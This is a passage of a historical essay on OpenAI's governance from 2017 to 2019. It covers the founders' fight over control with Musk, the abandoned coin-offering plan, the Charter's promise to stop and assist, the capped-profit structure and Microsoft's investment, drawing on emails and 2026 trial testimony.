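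Then they applied Musk's fear of Hassabis to Musk himself. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote. "So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could choose a different one.

This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Musk objected to the power Hassabis would have if DeepMind succeeded, though he had never shown that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator. The September terms would have given Musk similar power if OpenAI succeeded. Musk could have answered that he was more trustworthy than Hassabis, but then OpenAI's safety would have depended on his good intentions. But Brockman and Sutskever didn't describe the other structure or explain how it would attract the money they needed.

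They also doubted Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too. They said that his stated reasons kept changing, and that they hadn't been able to trust his judgment fully because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve and what he would give up for it. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with having stood firm on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question.

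One of their smaller concerns was that Musk would buy Cerebras through Tesla, which had a duty to make money for its shareholders. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough.

Musk testified in 2026 that the two had gone back on their agreement and that they really wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". He was right that they had changed their minds late, and they admitted that money had influenced them. But by 20 September they were offering to give up their shares to keep working with him, which is hard to reconcile with his account of their motives.

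Musk replied nine minutes later, "This is the final straw." He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a ..." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup." An hour later he added that he wasn't pressing them to accept the old terms, which were "no longer on the table." Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

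Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, had reason to be annoyed when the people he was funding told him they had been hiding their objections. But he had been withholding his quarterly donation since August, before he knew about those objections. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

### Back to the nonprofit

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman told her he had lost a lot of trust in them and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. He was also bothered that they had kept the whole staff informed during the negotiation, which he thought was a distraction.

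Brockman and Sutskever never gave Musk the guarantee. OpenAI says that in early October Zilis passed on his conditions for a commitment to the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that they wouldn't quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They considered the terms but worried that the nonprofit couldn't raise enough money and that Musk could start a competitor without consequence. Zilis told them that a B-corp with Musk might still be possible, but not for another six to nine months.

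Musk did not apply the same recruiting rule to his own companies. That October he told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, that he had "no problem" with Rapoport pitching Neuralink jobs to OpenAI's staff. When asked about this in court, Musk said "it's a free world".

In January 2026 the judge cited Zilis's September 2017 email when she refused to throw out Musk's fraud claims before trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she also cited a private note from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit.

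### Donors, tokens and governments

OpenAI needed more donors if it was to stay a charity. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Zilis's email of 22 September. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, but he mentioned Holden Karnofsky, a leader in effective altruism, which tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. The move to a for-profit had irked Karnofsky, who may have offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything.

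That $100 million gift might have paid for most of the next year, since Brockman noted in November that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million in 2018. But OpenAI expected to need $10 billion eventually, a hundred times as much. Brockman recorded Musk saying that he had provided 70% of the cash, that other donors had shown little interest, and that they would "run to the hills" when they saw the full amount. Musk still encouraged OpenAI to try.

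By January 2018 they had another idea, an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organization sells digital tokens to the public. Buyers usually get no shares and no vote, and hope to exchange the tokens for a future service or sell them at a profit. An ICO might have raised a huge sum for OpenAI without giving any investor control. Zilis later called the plan an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers may have been meant to receive computing time.

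OpenAI says the sale would have involved a for-profit subsidiary and raised $10 billion. It also says that Musk agreed to the sale in mid-January and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem. The published emails contain no such message, but they show that he knew about the plan and didn't object at first. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future". Altman planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day, and Musk replied, "Absolutely."

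Altman didn't list the safety team's objections. One obvious danger was that thousands of token holders would have had a financial interest in OpenAI moving quickly, and they would have been hard to buy out if OpenAI later needed to slow down. Musk objected on 31 January that an ICO would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman answered that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking", and OpenAI dropped the plan.

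Governments were another possible source of money. The last step in Brockman's July plan was a "Government project", which he didn't explain. According to a 2026 New Yorker report, summarized in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Brockman mused in 2017 about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Policy adviser Page Hedley had been suggesting ways to avoid an arms race. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* notes that OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", while former employees stood by it.

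The published emails contain no mention of bidding, although a long redaction follows the words "Government project" in Brockman's email of 21 July. He plausibly raised the idea, since several former employees reportedly remember it. There is less reason to think OpenAI ever planned to carry it out. By January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI should offer governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", which few governments would have accepted from an organization auctioning its technology to their rivals.

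### The emails of 31 January 2018

Karpathy, by then working for Musk at Tesla, emailed him on 31 January a count of the papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks. Google had submitted 83, and the universities that came next had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later, forecasting "certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

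Musk saw two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI research at Tesla, and thought they might do both. Expanding OpenAI would require much larger donations and "highly credible people" on the board. He was unhappy with how the others had managed OpenAI, and said that if they didn't fix things, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

Musk also asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Karpathy replied that night, mainly about cost. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might now be spending $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, and 2.5% of that would cover even the higher figure. OpenAI's revenue that year had been about $13 million. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and that its funding model could not reach the scale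 needed to compete.

He then considered where the money could come from. Becoming a for-profit company would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product would distract OpenAI from research, and investors might push it in the wrong directions. A partnership with Apple or Amazon would fail because the companies were too different. He thought Tesla could serve as OpenAI's "cash cow" because it already had a mass-market car with a computer and an internet connection. If OpenAI helped it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, Tesla could sell many more cars and trucks and use the revenue to pay for AI research on Google's scale.

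Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, writing, "Andrej is exactly right." He thought that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

Karpathy was right that donations could not match Google's spending. His case for Tesla was weaker because it depended on self-driving cars that Tesla still wasn't selling in early 2021. He saw nothing else that might bring in "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Investors have since valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so he greatly underestimated the for-profit option he had set aside. A merger would also have revived September's dispute, because Musk ran Tesla and would have gained the control over OpenAI's work that Brockman and Sutskever had just refused him. Tesla also had the same duty to shareholders that had worried the two men about Cerebras.

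Musk had already spent months pressing them to join Tesla. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially, but its team didn't want to work there. OpenAI also says that Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and a colleague spent a lot of time on Tesla's driver-assistance system after Musk asked for help with it in early 2017.

Brockman had replied to Musk at 10:56 p.m. on 31 January, about an hour before Karpathy sent his cost argument. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course but wanted to expand OpenAI itself. He proposed that over three years it build its own AI hardware, a massive data center and the best software team. It would grow to 100 people by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020. He dismissed the conference figures because OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. He reported that potential backers had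 an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

He thought OpenAI's "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground". To keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity, and put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than fight a nuclear war. He wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

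Taken literally, this meant that OpenAI would let DeepMind win if OpenAI could beat it only by neglecting safety. This departed from Musk's view that nothing could be worse than falling behind, and it is the clearest statement in these emails that OpenAI should accept losing. But Brockman was ruling out recklessness at the end of a race, and he still wanted to compete hard until then. In the same email he proposed tripling the staff every year. He also told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group, "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

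He may not have expected to face a choice between speed and caution, because he believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety within three years, "at least in broad strokes". If he had been right, OpenAI could have been both first and careful. That choice still exists nearly nine years later because methods for keeping AI systems safe are still imperfect.

### Musk leaves the board

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could get that much money. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and suggested a one-line resignation, effective from 20 February.

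Altman testified that Musk's departure lifted the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Bloomberg reported that Altman also said people worried about funding and wondered whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us". But when Musk left the video meeting where he announced his departure, Zilis texted him that Sutskever was "visibly devastated". On New Year's Day, Sutskever had called Musk the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world".

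In the same conversation, Zilis asked whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. Musk told her to stay "close and friendly", but said he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla and expected more to follow. In the texts, which Field quotes, he said OpenAI had "little chance" of being "a serious force" if he focused on AI at Tesla. He was therefore prepared to weaken one possible rival to Google to build another, although he had said three weeks earlier that even Tesla had only a small chance. He kept paying rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he hoped Tesla's hardware had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

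Zilis was more worried about DeepMind than about which company Musk chose. She told him there was a "very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down, and called this "the only nonnegotiable net good action I can see." She thought Musk underestimated his own ability to influence Hassabis directly "or otherwise slow him down". She didn't suggest a method, but assured Musk that she wasn't a malicious person. Altman had argued in 2015 for building a competitor because nobody could stop AI. Less than three years later, Zilis, one of the people closest to the project, thought the competitor wasn't enough. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis "in a meaningful way" and said they could talk about it by phone that evening.

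## March 2018 to July 2019: the Charter, the capped-profit company and Microsoft

Musk's departure left OpenAI without its largest donor just as its leaders were planning to spend billions of dollars. In the spring of 2018 Altman was working on a public statement of principles and on a way for investors to put money into a charity's research. He sent Musk a draft on 2 April, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. OpenAI published the statement as the Charter on 9 April.

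In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had "creative work", and removing "creative" changed the test from most creative work to most work of any kind. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build AGI that benefited everyone. Read literally, that could include Google, although in May 2015 Altman had wanted "someone other than Google to do it first."

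### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Scott Alexander had imagined a careful developer losing such a race to a reckless one. Two careful laboratories can also make each other careless if each fears that the other will finish first. If one drops out and helps the other, the remaining laboratory can take longer.

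OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI required nothing of DeepMind or anyone else in return for the promise, and the trigger included a number, which makes it more specific than most statements of principle. But the Charter doesn't name anyone to judge the other project's values or its chances, so OpenAI would presumably have judged both for itself. Two weeks after OpenAI published the Charter, Zilis told Musk that the Dota bot's sharp improvement was making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. If progress in a video game could change their forecasts, a rival's chance of success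 was hard to estimate, and they could easily have disagreed about whether it had passed 50%.

The condition about values was probably harder to meet. DeepMind was the most likely project to get close to AGI first, and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". In July 2018 Zilis sent Musk a rumor, which she had heard from Altman and another friend, that some of Hassabis's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones to talk away from him. This was hearsay about a competitor, but people who believed it would have been unlikely to call DeepMind value-aligned. The promise may never have covered DeepMind, the rival OpenAI's founders had in mind when they started.

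### On the cutting edge

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI changes society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. Its research already matched this principle. In written testimony for a House of Representatives hearing on 18 April, Clark (2018) said on OpenAI's behalf that much of its research was "about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities in specific areas", and gave the Dota project as an example.

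In theory, this principle is compatible with the promise to stop, because a laboratory can compete hard for years and then stop when another gets close. Being near the front might make the promise more valuable, since a laboratory that was far behind would have little help to offer and might not know how close the leader was.

In practice, the Charter's goal of staying on the cutting edge conflicts with its promise to help another project instead of racing it. To stay on the cutting edge, OpenAI had to keep up with whoever was spending the most and moving the fastest, which would shrink the leader's lead and leave it less time for testing. The promise covered only "late-stage" development, so it did not discourage OpenAI from racing before then. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause in the same limited way, as helping others "instead of racing with them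 in late-stage AGI development".

Staying at the cutting edge was compatible with the promise, but it also made the promise less likely to take effect. Suppose OpenAI's leaders believed that DeepMind had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and that OpenAI had a 50% chance. DeepMind would have passed the threshold, but OpenAI's staff could reasonably have argued that they might still get there first and so had no duty to stop. If OpenAI's chance was only 5%, the duty would have been clear. But DeepMind would then have had little reason to hurry because of OpenAI, so OpenAI's withdrawal would have done little for safety. The promise was therefore vaguest in a close race, when it was most needed.

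OpenAI also wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had privately told his colleagues much the same in January 2016.

### From a 50-fold cap to the "spirit of a donation"

In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Altman was already looking for investors. On 31 January, Brockman had told Musk that Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering. Zilis described the plan in a 25 March email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Four or five large companies would invest, and their return would be "capped at 50x" if OpenAI built something like a money-making AGI.

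Zilis added that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons". She presumably meant that they cared more about using OpenAI's technology than about the return on their shares, so a cap would matter little to them. By 23 April, Altman had settled on equity with a fixed maximum return, sold through what Zilis called a "rather unique subsidiary structure". He wanted to raise the first round within four to six weeks, mostly from Reid Hoffman, but the round took until the following March.

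Microsoft's executives had heard about the commercial plans even earlier. On 7 March 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and others, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather researchers so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back."

Musk's lawyers used this email to argue that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. In May 2026 Scott testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI could pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board (GeekWire). The email is about what donors in general had meant to fund, which is a broader concern than the one he described in court, though he may well have been thinking of Hoffman.

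Scott testified that over dinner with Altman in Menlo Park later in 2018, he learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board, that OpenAI was raising $500 million, and that Altman was leaving YC to run OpenAI full time. Scott found the capped-profit structure "surprising and interesting", but Microsoft was still far from committing to a deal.

Altman emailed Musk the term sheet, a summary of the proposed investment, on 31 August 2018. According to the warning at the top, quoted in Field's list of trial exhibits, investors could lose everything and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It could reinvest all its cash flow in research, and the nonprofit's directors would owe their duties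 to the nonprofit alone.

Altman told Musk he probably wouldn't take any shares, because he wasn't "doing this for the money anyway" and liked the idea of having no conflict of interest. He said he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the terms the same day and called them a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to claim that investors weren't very focused on their returns. He overlooked that the investors would have much less power than those in an ordinary company. But he was right about the returns, because the investors negotiated what multiple of their money they could get back, which donors don't do.

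Musk admitted in court that he "didn't read the whole document", an OpenAI term sheet that was apparently four pages long, according to *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?*, a courtroom update from The Verge. OpenAI's lawyer asked him to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he objected to the change. Musk raised his voice and repeated that he had no problem with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm.

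### Musk gives OpenAI a 0% chance

On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk a progress report. He wrote that OpenAI was advancing quickly on language, and he hoped it could generate short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. He was also working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. He thought OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

Nine days later Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman, copying Altman and Zilis, that he put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" at 0%, not 1%, without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis, and compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly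 behind SpaceX.

Altman asked to meet and discuss how to raise the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a way to get the capital, but was executing too slowly. "None of us want to be Bezos here!" he wrote. Musk replied that OpenAI would only fall further behind and that Altman was underestimating his competitors. They agreed to meet in Puerto Rico that week.

Musk's forecast depended on OpenAI not changing, but within seven months OpenAI had a new structure and $1 billion from Microsoft, so the forecast was never tested. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline lists the email as a step towards the capped-profit company. The email can't have prompted the new structure, because Altman had sent Musk the term sheet almost four months before, but it may have affected how much money Altman looked for. If Scott remembered the size of the round correctly, Musk was telling OpenAI's leaders that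 they were trying to raise too little. By 6 March 2019, Altman was discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment".

### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI." It would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers, and "attracting and retaining talented people". It wanted to raise this money while still serving its mission, and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance.

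The draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier gave a different reason. According to the draft, OpenAI had "needed to" scale faster because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field", and it hadn't been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit. The published version omits other laboratories' spending and OpenAI's difficulty raising money, and changes "needed" to "decided".

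OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a kind of company in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the proceeds. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, and each signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

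Two rules dealt with conflicts of interest on the nonprofit's board:

- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time.
- Only directors without a stake could vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any payout to investors or staff.

The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have had a stake, leaving at least five free to vote on a payout. The rules covered shares but not other kinds of interest. Altman, who has said he never held equity, could apparently vote on these questions even though he was the company's chief executive.

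The cap limited how much of the proceeds a limited partner could keep, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner, set it at 100 times the investment for the first round, and expected to set it lower in later rounds.

Take an investor who put in $10 million in the first round. The most it could ever receive was 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion. If its claim grew to $5 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The table compares this with the 50-fold cap that Altman had been considering a year earlier:

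| Value of the claim | Investor keeps, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit gets | Investor keeps, 50-fold cap | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $500 million | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion |

An investor could thus multiply its money by 20, as in the first row, without owing the nonprofit anything. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". A profit may have been unlikely, but the terms allowed investors to make one.

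OpenAI later explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove its incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap removes that incentive for investors who have reached it, because further profits go to the nonprofit, but in 2019 every investor was well short of it and had the same reasons to hurry as any other shareholder.

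The nonprofit's control was a stronger safeguard than the cap. Its board could refuse to make payouts, and in an October 2022 text Altman told Musk that it could also "cancel all equity if needed for safety". This protection depended on directors being willing to use their power against the company's funders.

OpenAI expected its daily work to stay the same, with about 100 employees developing technology rather than products, though "at increased pace and scale". It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI." The draft also said that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim", but the published version left this out. Four months later, OpenAI agreed to license its technology to Microsoft.

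On the afternoon of the announcement, Musk sent Altman a Bloomberg story about it and asked him to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Altman replied "on it" seven minutes later. OpenAI says that it offered Musk shares several times over the years and that he declined.

### Why Microsoft invested

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Their joint press release (Microsoft, 2019) described a plan to build "a computational platform in Azure of unprecedented scale". OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling new AI technologies. In a post for OpenAI (2019), Brockman added that Microsoft would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. He wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but "that would mean changing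 our focus." OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". GeekWire reports that Microsoft also had an option to invest a second $1 billion.

Neither announcement mentions Google, but Microsoft's internal emails from the previous month do. On 12 June Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over "game-playing" stunts, and that this "was a mistake." The laboratories had since used the infrastructure built for those projects to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he "got very, very worried."

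He gave the example of BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft knew the design but took about six months to train its own version of the large model because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had about a year to put the model into its products and move on to bigger ones. Scott reported that models like BERT had just raised one measure of how well Google Search answered questions by 10 percentage points, and that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good."

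He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". His example shows a delay of only about one year, and he was writing to Gates, who doubted that Microsoft should invest. But the court redacted most of the email, and the redacted parts may include more evidence. The same day, Nadella forwarded it to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, calling it a "Very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this". The exchange became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) recounts in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

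Scott and Hood made a similar case when they asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment that June. They wrote that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. They said building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. Scott also wanted an Azure customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build, a role Google's own laboratories filled for Google.

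Nadella testified in his deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. He said that he and Scott decided to invest in OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Scott's email supports Nadella's testimony on the importance of language models, though the unredacted part is mostly about Google's lead and Microsoft's poor infrastructure.

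Microsoft also expected to make money, mainly from Azure rather than from its shares. On 14 July Hood wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", so she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Azure revenue to bring Microsoft far more than any capped return. The cap didn't apply to that revenue, so Microsoft had a financial reason to want OpenAI to use as much computing as possible, in addition to its wish to catch up with Google.

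OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and Microsoft, their largest investor, now wanted one too. This made the two companies natural partners, but it also gave Microsoft little reason to welcome a decision by OpenAI to slow down. Within six months they had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

### Whether Microsoft's terms weakened the promise

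When it announced OpenAI LP, OpenAI had restated the stop-and-assist clause, saying it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. It cited the Charter for this, although the Charter mentions assisting another project, not merging with one.

The change of wording mattered once Microsoft invested. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists "Major Decisions" needing the limited partners' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority vote, weighted by how much money each partner had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies that the other partners had contributed about $176 million. Microsoft could therefore block a merger, although it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

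The terms therefore weakened one way of keeping the promise. In March 2019 OpenAI had offered to merge with a safer rival at its investors' expense, but by July its main investor could block such a merger. If the rival was DeepMind, Microsoft would have had to approve a merger with a laboratory owned by Google, the company it hoped to catch by investing in OpenAI. OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft was obliged to consent, because investors had also agreed that the Charter came before their returns. It is unclear from GeekWire's account which agreement would have prevailed.

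There is less evidence that the terms weakened the promise in the Charter. OpenAI could have stopped competing, shared its safety research or lent its staff to another project without merging with anyone. None of these steps is on the list of major decisions that GeekWire describes, and neither is the stop-and-assist clause. Microsoft would still have had plenty of influence, because OpenAI depended on it for computers and hoped for more of its money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on its investments, testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request for approval. His testimony is somewhat reassuring about how Microsoft used its veto, but it doesn't show what Microsoft would have done if OpenAI had asked to join a competitor.

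Another term of the 2019 deal favored OpenAI by letting its board cut off Microsoft's access to new technology once the board decided that OpenAI had built AGI. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time. But the provision would have taken effect too late to help OpenAI keep the Charter's promise to stop and assist. Under the Charter's typical trigger, OpenAI might have had to stand aside up to two years before anyone built AGI, while Microsoft still had all its rights.

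Both commitments seem to have ended in April 2026. Willison (2026) traces the history of the AGI provision and dates its apparent end to 27 April, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI also published new principles that month, and according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they don't mention stepping aside for another project.

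## Whether OpenAI raced before it had a profit motive

By the time Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind for more than three and a half years. To say that it raced before it had a profit motive is to claim both that the nonprofit set its pace, spending or risks by what DeepMind was doing, and that nobody stood to gain financially while it did so. The first claim is largely true, but the second depends on whose gain is meant.

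### Signs of racing

An ambitious laboratory would want good researchers and fast computers even without rivals, so better evidence that OpenAI was racing comes from decisions it would probably not have made without them. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries because of a rumor about DeepMind's counteroffers. Musk chose the $1 billion figure for the announcement by looking at what Google and Facebook were spending. In July 2017 Sutskever counted Google's and DeepMind's GPUs before asking for 5,000.

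Brockman testified that guests at a July 2015 dinner in Menlo Park discussed whether it was too late to start a laboratory that could compete with DeepMind (Luciano-Adams, *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*). On the afternoon of OpenAI's launch, Musk emailed the new staff that organizations they knew well had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds.

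Most of the combative language in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is Musk's, but the others also measured OpenAI against DeepMind. When Brockman defended OpenAI's record to Musk in January 2018, he wrote that the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot.

OpenAI also published much of its research, including work that DeepMind used, which is a sign that it was not racing. On 20 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" for its parkour results, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump over obstacles. A laboratory that cared only about beating DeepMind would not have published an algorithm that DeepMind could use. Sutskever reported this as an achievement, so he seems to have valued the recognition more than the lead. But recognition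 also attracted recruits, which is partly why OpenAI published its research.

OpenAI's leaders also wrote down limits on racing, in Brockman's email of January 2018 and in the Charter that April. These limits applied only to the last stage before AGI, and they came more than two years after the first pay rise.

OpenAI raced DeepMind in its hiring and spending plans, but apparently not in the risks it took. The published record contains no case from these years in which OpenAI skipped a safety precaution to keep up, though few precautions were needed because its systems mostly played games and controlled simulated robots. OpenAI also had a small budget, with revenue in 2016 of about a twentieth of what DeepMind spent that year.

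### Whose profit?

OpenAI, as an organization, had no profit motive when it started competing with DeepMind in 2015 and 2016. It was a charity with no shareholders, funded by donations. At the launch it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Brockman testified that he had edited this line, which said "unencumbered" in Musk's draft, and that he took it to mean freedom: "We had not made commitments." Brockman was a defendant accused of breaking a commitment, so this reading helps his case, but it also fits Musk's November 2015 email about eventually earning more than the laboratory's costs.

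OpenAI also had no investors until OpenAI LP's first funding round. Microsoft had a commercial reason to supply cheap computing, but it could get the publicity it wanted whether or not OpenAI reached AGI first.

It is harder to say whether the staff had a profit motive. In his email of 25 May 2015, Altman proposed "startup-like compensation if it works", which would have given researchers a profit motive in the ordinary sense, since they would have become richer if the project succeeded. A month later he had changed the plan so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". That November, Brockman was sending recruits a job offer and a second letter promising them 0.25% of each YC batch (the group of startups that YC funds at one time) they were present for. The stock was formally payment for advising YC.

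A researcher with this stock would make money if YC's startups did well, whether OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI. The stock was a reason to join OpenAI, and to stay for the next batch, but not to hurry. It shows that OpenAI competed for staff as a startup would, but it is poor evidence that money drove the race. Several recruits also gave up a lot of money to join. In August 2017 Brockman argued to Zilis that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

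The founders' incentives changed that summer, when they began negotiating shares in a company of their own. In September Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return" drive their decisions. OpenAI would remain a charity for another year and a half, but its founders now hoped to profit from its success.

### Brockman's journal

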